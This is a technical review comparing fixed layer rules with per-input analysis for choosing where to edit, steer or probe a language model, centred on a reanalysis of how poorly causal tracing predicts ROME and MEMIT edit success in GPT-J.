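# Choosing where to intervene in a language model: fixed layer and module rules compared with analysis of each input

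## Layers, modules and the ways of choosing where to intervene

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are learned in training rather than written by hand. A developer who wants to correct a wrong fact, make the model refuse fewer harmless requests or remove dangerous knowledge therefore cannot do so by editing a line of code. The developer can retrain the model or use an intervention, which is a change to the weights, or to the internal values the model computes while processing a text (its activations), meant to change its behaviour. Interventions take little compute and can be narrow, but the developer has to choose where in the network to make them.

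Some people choose where to intervene by a fixed position rule, which depends only on depth, module type or token position and gives the same place for every input. An example is "edit an early-to-middle MLP layer" (MLPs are one of the two kinds of module in these networks). Others measure first, using either concept-level analysis, which averages a measurement over many prompts about one concept or behaviour to find one location for it, or input-specific analysis, which measures a single input to find a location for that input alone. Localisation means identifying the model parts responsible for a fact or behaviour, by any method. It takes extra computation and doesn't always lead to better interventions.

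### A prompt's route through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers: 28 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights that fact-editing researchers have used heavily, and 32 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Every layer has two modules, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or "feed-forward network" in some papers), and each adds its output to the running vector for each token. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, express this as a sum. For any one token, it is

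$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the token's vector after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ is what attention adds in that layer and $m^{(l)}$ is what the MLP adds.

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier modules have added, and it does no processing of its own. Whatever one module adds stays available to all later ones unless something cancels it.

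Attention consists of several heads working in parallel, and it is the only part of the network that carries information from one token position to another. In ordinary left-to-right models, it carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), researchers often treat the two matrices as a memory in which the first detects a pattern and the second adds whatever training has associated with it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

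A language model has many places where one could intervene. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) counted 1,089 at a single token position in Mistral-7B, a mid-sized open model: 33 points along the residual stream, 32 MLP outputs and 1,024 attention heads.

A good model continues the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced about 1,200 prompts like this one through each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. In the early layers, the MLPs at "Music", the last token of the subject, add information associated with the company to that position's vector. Attention then carries the relation ("is owned by") to the final position. In the upper layers, attention heads at the final position extract from the "Music" vector the attribute that fits the relation, which makes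 "Apple" the most likely next token. Much of the evidence came from blocking attention between positions. When Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the subject over a window of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. They saw the extraction step in roughly 70% of predictions, so this route is typical but not universal.

Later work seems to cast doubt on the idea that a fact is located in a single layer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested 2,000 facts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. For each fact, they searched for a set of layers, none of them dispensable, that had to process the subject before the model could answer. The sets averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial token vector as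 a step, and many of them skipped layers. In about 80% of cases, a different and deeper set of layers could also produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues found these backup routes by intervening on the models, and they say it is unclear whether the models use them in normal operation.

### Editing, steering, probing and unlearning

Editing a fact means changing weights so that the model gives a new answer to a factual prompt. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix $W$ of one MLP as a store of key–value pairs. The key $k_*$ is the activation inside that MLP at the subject's last token, averaged over several contexts. The value $v_*$ is an output vector, found by optimisation, that makes the model produce the new answer, say "Paris" as the location of the Space Needle. ROME then replaces $W$ with

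$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and keeps the disturbance to other stored pairs small, while $\Lambda$ scales the change to the gap between the old output and the new one. A good edit also has to carry over to paraphrases of the prompt and leave neighbouring facts alone. The user has to name the layer before any of this starts.

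Steering leaves the weights untouched. A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to the activations at run time to push the output towards a behaviour, such as flattering the user or refusing a request. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, give the usual recipe. Collect $N$ prompts, each with one response that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, record the residual stream at layer $l$ for both responses, and average the differences:

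$$v^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+(l)} - a_i^{-(l)}\right)$$

While the model runs, $h^{(l)}$ becomes $h^{(l)} + \alpha v^{(l)}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behaviour. A common measure of success is steerability, the slope of the model's preference for the target answer against $\alpha$. The vector can have no effect if the layer is poorly chosen.

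A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true or which demographic group a prompt describes. Probes don't change the model, so they aren't interventions, but people use their accuracy to decide where to intervene. Using a probe as a safety monitor also requires choosing where in the model to apply it.

Unlearning means removing chosen knowledge, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon, from a trained model while keeping the rest. Some methods update the weights to raise the model's error on the unwanted text; others disrupt the activations that such text produces at selected layers. Unlike a fact edit, unlearning need not install a replacement answer. By the strictest standard, the model should behave as if the material had never been in its training data. Choosing where to intervene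 means choosing which weights the update may change.

### Four levels of specificity

For all of these activities, the choice of place can rest on more or less information:

1. A rule of thumb for all models, such as "steer at middle depth".
2. One layer for a given model, found by trying layers on that model.
3. One location for each concept or behaviour.
4. One location for each input.

A rule of thumb requires no analysis of the input, but it can fail completely. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, calls the middle layer "the standard heuristic" for steering. That layer worked for steering refusal in a small Llama model. But when Billa tried to turn "London" answers into "Paris" in two other small models, Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering at the middle layer had no effect, while steering at a later layer worked in both. The corresponding rule for facts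 is to intervene on early MLPs, and it may not hold across model families either. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the early-MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen-based models the earliest attention modules contributed more to recall.

Finding one good layer for a model usually takes a layer sweep, which means trying the intervention at every layer and keeping the best. Averaged measurements can replace the sweep. ROME's default in GPT-J, layer 6, came from averaged causal tracing, a form of localisation that corrupts an input, restores one internal state from the clean run and measures how far this recovers the right answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, that the choice of layer predicted edit success far better than causal tracing did. They learned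 which layers were good by editing GPT-J at nine of them, not from a rule of thumb. Many results in favour of a "fixed" layer likewise use the same layer for every input, but only after someone has searched for it on that model.

A "fixed" layer can still differ from one target behaviour to another. *Where to Steer* (2026), a paper on picking a steering layer for each input, compares its method with a fixed-layer baseline chosen by sweeping all layers separately for each behaviour and keeping the one with the highest mean steerability. This is a much stronger baseline than always using the middle layer.

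Different concepts seem to need different layers, at least for steering. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports the best layer for four behaviours in three models. In the Llama model, it was layer 10 for refusal, 14 for sycophancy, 16 for sentiment and 20 for toxicity. The best layer also varied by model. For refusal, it was layer 20 in Qwen and layer 8 in Mistral. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) likewise finds the useful region "highly concept-dependent" and notes that earlier work often used the same layer, or handful of layers, for every concept.

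The most specific option is to choose a location for each input. *Where to Steer* defines the right layer for an input as the one that maximises steerability on that input, but nobody can compute this without knowing the answer the steering should produce. The layer is therefore an oracle choice, meaning the best location found with information unavailable in practice. It serves as an upper limit for usable methods, which have to predict the layer from the prompt.

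The two approaches also differ in how much computation they need. Hundia and colleagues' full sweep covered 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 settings per behaviour, and they scored each setting on 50 validation questions. That makes about 5,500 short runs, after which the chosen layer can be used for every later input for that behaviour and model. Causal tracing restores one state at a time, so a ten-token prompt in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, needs at least 280 runs, and each new prompt of that length needs at least 280 more. On this rough count, tracing requires more runs than the sweep after about twenty prompts.

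### Readable, causal and editable

The claim that a model stores something "at layer 12" may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own experiment. The information may be readable there, so that a probe with access only to that layer recovers it on examples it was not trained on. The layer may have a causal effect, so that changing its activations changes the model's behaviour predictably. Or the knowledge may be editable there, so that updating only that layer's weights changes it, carries over to rephrased questions and leaves unrelated knowledge intact.

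A successful probe doesn't show that the rest of the network uses what the probe finds, because information can be present in the residual stream without affecting the answer. In Robbani's study of Mistral-7B, one attention head in layer 11 arranged demographic groups much as their opinions do in American survey data. A linear probe on that head's 128 numbers came 21–31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did. Yet replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. The probe recovered almost none of the ordering of groups on individual questions, but it still extracted far more than the model's output reflected. Similarly, in Billa's experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network could recover over 90% of the answers to prompts like "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," from layer 5 of 26, while steering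 on factual concepts worked only in late layers.

The layers where a feature is easiest to read can also be the layers where intervening has the largest effect. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gendered language in prompts, found that probe accuracy peaked at layer 5 and that swapping activations between paired prompts had its largest effect in layers 0 to 7. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because nearly every layer looks causally important. The effect of swapping, measured by how far the output distribution shifts, fell only from about 6.5 in those layers to 5.4 at layer 22.

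It is just as uncertain whether a causally important location is a good place to edit. Causal tracing finds where the information for an answer travels during one run of the model. An edit has to override that information on every future run, and it may be able to do so from another location. Hochman and colleagues suggest that if recall needs several transformations of the subject's vector, an edit can succeed by interfering with any one of them, wherever the fact is stored. A successful edit at one layer is also poor evidence that the layer is special, unless someone has tried the same edit, with the same budget, at other layers.

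Causal tracing and direct trials of editing sometimes point to the same region. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran both tests on models that fill in masked words using context from both sides, and on comparable left-to-right models. Both tests picked out the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. One of the left-to-right models was Qwen2.5-7B, so this result seems to conflict with Choe and colleagues' finding that attention matters more in Qwen models. Their main Qwen results come from a 1.5-billion-parameter version, so the difference may be due to model size or to the details of the tracing.

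Researchers have done the least work comparing where a probe can read a fact with where an edit can change it. Probe accuracy at a layer is therefore weak evidence that an edit there will work, and a successful edit does not show that a probe could have read the fact at that layer.

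## Editing facts in GPT-J: layer choice against causal tracing

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's default layer from averaged causal traces, on the idea that an edit should go where the model stores facts. If this works because tracing finds the stored fact, then editing each fact at the layer where its own trace peaks should work even better. Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J and found that a fact's trace at a layer barely predicted how well an edit at that layer would work.

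The paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. Its result is for GPT-J, a 2021 model that is small and old by current standards.

### Tracing one fact

In an example from Hase and colleagues, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Causal tracing runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves every activation.
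2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds noise again but puts one saved clean activation back, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The tracing effect is the difference between the last two runs:

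$$\text{Tracing effect} = p(o_{true} \mid s_{noise}, r, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p(o_{true} \mid s_{noise}, r)$$

Here $s_{noise}$ is the noised subject, $r$ is the relation ("is in the city of"), $o_{true}$ is the right answer and $v_{(t,\ell)}$ is the clean activation at token $t$ and layer $\ell$. A large effect means this activation alone carries enough information about the subject to restore the right answer.

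Restoring the output of a single MLP usually changes little, so researchers restore a window of neighbouring layers. Meng and colleagues used ten layers and Hase and colleagues mostly used five. The forum post *But is it really in Rome?* points out that a ten-layer trace can't single out one layer. The window size also shifts where the effect peaks. A window of ten centred on layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10, while one centred on layer 1 loses half its width at the edge of the model, so wide windows bias the results towards layer 5 over the layers before it.

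### From averaged traces to a default layer

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the full state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored only MLP outputs at that token, the recovery peaked at 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention outputs. Late layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which they had expected because the model is about to produce its answer there.

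Meng and colleagues then tested whether this effect depended on the MLPs. They restored a clean state as before but kept the later MLP outputs for that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention instead produced no such change. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers turn a representation of the subject into facts about it.

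ROME tests this idea by changing one of those MLPs. The contexts it averages over to get the key $k_*$ are 50 short random texts placed before the subject. The search for the value $v_*$ also penalises changes to how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that moving the Space Needle to Paris doesn't turn it into, say, a museum. The scaling vector in the weight update is

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

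Multiplying the updated matrix by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, so the MLP outputs the new value for this subject. The edit is "rank-one" because the change to the matrix is the product of two vectors. The edit always shifts the output in the same direction, by an amount that depends on how closely the incoming activation matches the key.

This procedure requires choosing a layer. The averaged traces pointed to a band of middle layers, and Meng and colleagues conjectured that any MLP in that band could store any fact equally well, so the layer would not need to be chosen separately for each fact. They also tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalized best to paraphrases at layer 18, which is in the band. The default for GPT-J became layer 6.

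The defaults worked well on CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for these tests by pairing true facts with false replacements to which the model initially assigns low probability. In GPT-J, ROME edits on 2,000 of these pairs made the new answer more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% with paraphrased prompts. For neighbouring subjects that the edits should not have affected, the true answer was still more probable 78.9% of the time.

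ROME's successor, MEMIT, relies on averaged traces too. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, repeated the freezing test on GPT-J and found that the MLPs' contribution faded after layer 8. They therefore edited six layers, 3 to 8, instead of one. (Their count seems to start from zero, since Hase and colleagues give the same band as 4 to 9.) MEMIT first finds a vector $z$ that would produce the new answer if it replaced the state $h^L$ at the last layer of the band, $L$. It then works upwards, asking the MLP at each layer $l$ to supply

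$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}$$

MEMIT spreads each edit over six layers. The first layer closes a sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and the target, the second closes a fifth of what remains, and so on, with the activations recomputed after every step. After 10,000 facts were inserted into GPT-J, the edited model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% of the time with ROME applied one fact at a time.

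So averaged tracing led to layers where editing works. This doesn't show that tracing explains why editing works there, because the averages could be the same even if a fact's trace were unrelated to the best place to edit that fact. When Hase and colleagues traced facts in GPT-J individually, many traces peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. Yet ROME changed these facts too.

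### Comparing traces with edits, fact by fact

Hase and colleagues started from about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, since there is nothing to localise if the model doesn't produce the fact. They used ROME to edit each fact separately at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and at the default layer 6. (Their appendix lists 24 in place of 25.)

Their main measure of success was the rewrite score:

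$$\frac{p_{after}(o_{false} \mid s, r) - p_{before}(o_{false} \mid s, r)}{1 - p_{before}(o_{false} \mid s, r)}$$

The rewrite score is 1 if the edit makes the false target certain and 0 if the edit has no effect. They rescaled the tracing effect similarly, so that 1 means full recovery of the original probability, and took the largest value across tokens at each layer. This gave each fact one tracing effect and one rewrite score per layer.

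At layer 6, the correlation between the strength of a fact's trace and the success of editing it was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

They also fitted three regressions to predict the rewrite score and compared the variance explained (R²), the share of the differences in scores that each regression accounts for:

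| Information used to predict the rewrite score | R² |
|---|---|
| Edited layer only | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect only | 0.016 |
| Both, with their interaction | 0.948 |

Adding a fact's causal tracing result to a regression that already includes the edited layer raises the explained variance by 0.1 percentage points. The average edit score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing results didn't correlate with edit scores at individual layers, which also suggests that tracing adds little.

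The 0.947 figure applies only to the rewrite score. For paraphrased prompts, layer alone explained 27.9% of the variance and tracing added 2.4 points. For neighbouring subjects, layer explained only 1.1% and tracing added about half a point. Layer choice is therefore a much weaker guide to whether an edit generalises properly, and tracing adds little to it.

### Five editing problems and four methods

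One possible reason for the mismatch is that tracing and editing are different tasks. Tracing restores a true answer to a damaged prompt, while ROME installs a false answer on an intact one. Hase and colleagues therefore varied the editing task to bring it closer to tracing. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

- Error Injection is the standard problem, in which the edit raises the probability of a false answer such as "Sweden".
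- Tracing Reversal raises the probability of whatever the model outputs when the subject is noised.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Amplification raises the probability of "Spain", which is often well below 1 even when the model answers correctly.
- Fact Forcing raises the probability of "Spain" on a prompt with a noised subject, as in causal tracing.

They tried each problem with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five adjacent layers. Constrained fine-tuning trains the chosen weights by ordinary gradient descent but limits how much each weight can change. MEMIT also edited five layers here, so that the edited layers could exactly match the five that the tracing restored.

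The table gives the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that layer alone explained, with the points that tracing added in brackets.

| Editing problem | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 75.6 (+0.2) | 77.5 (+0.2) | 94.7 (+0.1) | 67.7 (+0.1) |
| Tracing Reversal | 6.7 (+0.0) | 75.1 (+0.1) | 29.4 (+1.5) | 21.2 (+0.6) |
| Fact Erasure | 64.3 (+0.3) | 69.8 (+0.2) | 85.7 (+0.0) | 92.5 (+0.0) |
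| Fact Amplification | 38.3 (+1.0) | 42.4 (+1.1) | 88.0 (+0.0) | 90.5 (+0.1) |
| Fact Forcing | 69.7 (+2.7) | 63.4 (+3.2) | 42.2 (+0.3) | 34.5 (+0.9) |

Hase and colleagues report that layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, though the twenty values they list average about 61%. Layer isn't always a strong predictor, and it explained under 7% for Tracing Reversal with one-layer fine-tuning. But tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, even where layer left most of the variance unexplained.

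Fact Erasure is probably the most informative of these problems for anyone who wants to remove knowledge. Causal tracing added nothing measurable with ROME and MEMIT, even though deleting a fact would seem to depend more on finding it first than overwriting it does.

Fact Forcing with fine-tuning is a partial exception. Tracing alone explained about 10% of the variance there, and layer and tracing together explained 3 percentage points more than layer alone, a statistically significant gain. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noised input, because the other differences between the editing problems don't seem to matter. Results changed little with the target answer across Error Injection, Tracing Reversal and Fact Amplification, or with whether the edit raised or lowered a probability. So tracing has some predictive value when the edit has to work on the same kind of noised prompt that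 tracing uses. Nobody needs to edit such prompts in practice, and even for Fact Forcing, Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle MLP.

### Checks on the result

Hase and colleagues looked at the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, where at most three layers besides the peak had at least half the peak's effect. With ROME, layer alone explained 92.7% of the variance in this group, and tracing added 0.2 points. This counts against the explanation that tracing adds little because each fact is spread across all of GPT-J's layers, so that an edit at any layer would reach it.

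They got similar results with ten-layer windows, with GPT-2 XL, and with tracing effects taken only at the subject's last token, the position ROME edits. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset, layer explained 79.5% of the variance in ROME's rewrite score and tracing explained 4.2%. They also replaced causal tracing with another localisation method, which sets activations to zero in a normal run and measures how far the answer's probability falls, but this didn't predict edit success either.

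The best fixed layer depends partly on which kind of damage the editor cares about. An edit to one property of a subject can damage others, so the researchers sampled descriptions of each subject from the unedited model and measured how much the edit lowered their probability. By this measure, editing later layers was generally better, roughly the opposite of the pattern for the other scores. When the researchers averaged all the scores, the differences between layers shrank and the best region moved towards the middle of the model.

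### Why editing works away from the trace

Information about the subject builds up in the residual stream over many layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that one strong edit at a single layer may outweigh all of it, whether that layer comes before or after the ones that normally supply the fact. They summarise the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

They see a puzzle in their own explanation. Later layers need the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage to a transformer, so it should matter where new information enters the stream. Yet ROME works at almost any layer. As evidence of the damage from swapping, they cite 2021 work by Sumu Zhao and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. Meng and colleagues cite what seems to be the same work for nearly the opposite point, that layers can change places with little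 effect on behaviour, and use it to support their conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact. Settling which reading is fair would require checking which layers Zhao and colleagues swapped and how far apart they were.

The conjecture also reduces the apparent contradiction. If any middle layer can store any fact, edits should succeed across the middle of the model, and the exact peak of one fact's trace shouldn't matter much. But the conjecture doesn't predict success far outside the middle, and Hase and colleagues got high rewrite scores from layer 1 to layer 25.

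They still credit causal tracing with showing that early-to-middle MLPs matter at the subject's last token. ROME works better on average at that token than at others, so tracing seems to have helped with choosing the position, if not the layer. They add that this evidence also comes from averages, and that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger. If tracing and editing address different questions, as they argue, a successful edit isn't evidence for a claim about where a fact is stored, though many researchers had been using edits that way.

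They note that both datasets consist of short English prompts about simple relations between a subject and an object, and that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. They tested two models, the larger with 6 billion weights, and warn that bigger ones may not follow the same pattern. They also note that they covered only some of the available localisation and editing methods.

### Dormant pathways

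The most detailed reply gives a mechanism for editing a fact in a layer that doesn't store it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, start from a variant of activation swapping that changes only one direction inside an MLP. If $v$ is a direction of length one, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far the activations on prompts A and B point along it, the swap replaces the activation on prompt B with

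$$act_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

Suppose that $v$ is an equal mix of two perpendicular directions. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect, because the MLP's output matrix maps it to zero. The second could change the answer but has the same value on both prompts, so it is normally dormant. The difference along the first direction makes $p_A - p_B$ large, so the swap moves the activation along both directions. The movement along the second direction then changes the answer, even though neither direction was producing the answer before the swap.

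A ROME edit can work in much the same way. It changes the output matrix so that input along one direction produces output along another, and that input direction may have had no effect on the output before the edit. Makelov and colleagues imitated ROME edits in middle layers of GPT-2 XL by intervening on the activations along a single direction for each edit, and the imitation was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the matrix's output, the rewrite scores all fell below 0.001. They expect such pathways in nearly every MLP that lies between a component that writes some information to the residual stream and a later one that reads it. In a separate task about tracking names in a sentence, they found one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

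Makelov and colleagues don't regard this as a fault in ROME, since an edit is supposed to change the model. They think it is a mistake to infer from a successful edit that the layer stored the fact. But they judged success only by the rewrite score and a measure of overall disturbance, so they haven't shown that the imitation generalises as well as a real edit.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions. They apply the removal test to the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine in their own tiny example network. The test removes 80% of that direction's effect, so it can reject a correct explanation. They also criticise a related experiment on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such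 a direction may only force one particular answer.

The second criticism doesn't apply to the comparison with ROME, which used actual ROME edits, but the first does, because that comparison relies on the same removal test. Dormant pathways are therefore a plausible but unestablished explanation for Hase and colleagues' result. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a paper on learned interventions, treats that result and the dormant-pathway examples as related cases, in which the success of an intervention at a site doesn't match the effect of swapping the whole state there. The two sides disagree about what to conclude from this mismatch, but neither position would make a fact's trace a better guide to where to edit it.

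The same doubt about using edits as evidence applies beyond facts. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) trained the best possible interventions for truthfulness, both at attention heads chosen with probes and at randomly chosen heads. Interventions at the random heads often worked just as well.

### How editors have chosen layers since

Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, cite the 2023 result to explain why they skipped tracing and tested every layer of Llama 3 8B. At each layer, they edited 1,000 facts one at a time. The best was layer 1, counting from zero, where ROME scored 100% on the edited prompts, 98% on paraphrases and 86% on neighbouring facts. Layer 1 also did best in their sweep of Llama 2, although earlier work had recommended layer 5. The Llama 3 sweep took 32,000 edits per method, but a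 sweep only has to be run once per model.

In 2026, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that the best range of layers for editing overlapped with the traced region but didn't quite match it. It also chose its layers by direct measurement. These studies compare averages across layers, so they don't repeat Hase and colleagues' test of individual facts.

Some recent papers still use averaged tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) traced 100 CounterFact prompts in each of six models and edited the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. In OLMo2-7B, one of the six, recall was spread over layers 8 to 14. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) chose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B from averaged traces, but also tried MEMIT on eight candidate bands, using the same 1,000 facts for each. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, did no tracing and used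 the default layer from a software library.

Hase and colleagues' result counts against tracing each fact to decide where to edit it, but not against any of the three, which use the same layers for every fact in a model. Tracing each fact would also have been slow. On the single graphics card they used, tracing the 652 facts took about twelve hours, while editing all of them at eight different layers took about eight hours.

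## What a share of explained variance shows

In Hase and colleagues' regressions, the edited layer explains 94.7% of the variance in ROME's rewrite score and the causal trace explains 1.6%. Almost all of the 94.7% comes from one layer where ROME hardly works at all. The other tested layers give nearly the same rewrite score, so the large share doesn't show that choosing among them matters much.

### The arithmetic of R²

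R² compares the errors of a regression with the errors of always guessing the overall average. If $y_i$ is the success of edit $i$, $\bar{y}$ is the average over all edits and $\hat{y}_i$ is the regression's prediction, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

When layer is the only predictor, the regression's best prediction is the average score at that layer. R² is then the variance between the layer averages divided by the total variance, which also includes the variance within each layer. Added R² is the increase in R² from including a second predictor, here $R^2_{layer+trace} - R^2_{layer}$.

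Suppose someone makes the same number of edits at each of eight layers. Average success is 0.98 at seven of them and 0.30 at the eighth, and the standard deviation within every layer is 0.05. The variance between layers is

$$\tfrac{1}{8} \cdot \tfrac{7}{8} \cdot (0.98 - 0.30)^2 \approx 0.0506$$

and the variance within layers is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, so

$$R^2 = \frac{0.0506}{0.0506 + 0.0025} \approx 0.95$$

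Without the bad layer, R² falls to zero because the remaining layers have identical averages, even though the model and editing method haven't changed. Layer explains 95% of the variance in the full data, but someone who already knows to avoid the bad layer gains nothing more from choosing by depth.

R² also falls when individual results scatter more within layers. If the standard deviation within layers were 0.20, the same eight averages would give an R² of 0.56. Greater scatter seems to be why layer explained only 79.5% of the variance on zsRE, compared with 94.7% on CounterFact. Hase and colleagues list root mean square errors for the layer regression of 0.158 on zsRE and 0.073 on CounterFact, which imply almost the same variance between layers in both datasets.

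### How far the 94.7% rests on the last layer

The GPT-J data look much like the toy case. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except layer 28, the last. Hase and colleagues plot the averages for each layer without listing them, but the typical error of 0.073 gives a rough upper limit for the average at layer 28. Squaring the error gives an unexplained variance of 0.0053, which is 5.3% of the total, so the total variance is about 0.10. Since all the other averages are between 0.96 and 1, the average at layer 28 must be below about 0.07 to produce that much variance.

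The averages for the other layers all lie between 0.96 and 1, so their variance can't exceed 0.0004, which is about 0.4% of the total. At least 94 of the 94.7 percentage points therefore come from the difference between layer 28 and the rest. If the scatter within each layer is similar, layer would explain at most about 7% of the variance without layer 28. This breakdown is inferred from the published figures, and Hase and colleagues don't report it.

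ROME should fail at layer 28, the last layer, because no attention follows that layer's MLP. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", what ROME writes at "Needle" in that layer cannot reach the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The changed weights also act at the final token, but they would matter there only if the activation resembled the subject's key.

Hase and colleagues are right that layer predicts the rewrite score far better than tracing does, but this is little help in choosing among the layers that work. For paraphrased prompts, layer explained 27.9% of the variance, but that figure also includes layer 28, so it probably overstates how much the choice among working layers matters.

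High scores also create a ceiling effect. A rewrite score can't exceed 1, so when the average is 0.99, there is little variation for any predictor to explain. Hase and colleagues tuned their methods to score no higher than 99%, noting that it is easy to go higher, so the scores were close to the ceiling by design. A near-zero correlation between tracing and ROME's success is therefore weak evidence on its own. Better evidence comes from cases where scores have more room to vary, such as Tracing Reversal with one-layer fine-tuning, where tracing also explained none of the variation.

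Added R² has a ceiling because a second predictor can explain only the variance that the first leaves unexplained. For ROME's rewrite score, tracing added 0.1 of the remaining 5.3 percentage points, or about 2%. The same calculation gives about 3% for paraphrases and 9% for Fact Forcing with five-layer fine-tuning. Tracing looks slightly more useful when measured this way, but it is still a weak predictor.

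R² also doesn't show the direction of a relationship. Tracing added 0.9 points to the R² for ROME's overall score, which is the average of the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. But at most layers, facts with stronger traces tended to have slightly worse edits, so the gain in R² is no reason to edit where the trace is strong.

### Variance, correlation and gain

Someone deciding whether to analyse each input needs to know how much it would improve results over the best fixed layer. Neither variance explained nor a correlation within layers measures that improvement.

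| Question | What it compares | Answer for ROME's rewrite score in GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| How much variance does layer explain? | Edits at all tested layers, including bad ones | 94.7% |
| Does the trace predict success once depth is held constant? | Different facts edited at the same layer | Correlation of −0.13 at layer 6, near zero at most others |
| How much could choosing a layer for each fact gain? | Each fact's best layer against one layer for all facts | At most about 1 percentage point, since layer 6 averages 99% |

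Holding depth constant matters because traces and edit success both vary with depth. With one-layer fine-tuning on the standard editing problem, tracing alone explained 6.2% of the variance in edit success. Adding tracing to a regression that already included the layer explained only 0.2 percentage points more, so most of the apparent relationship came from depth.

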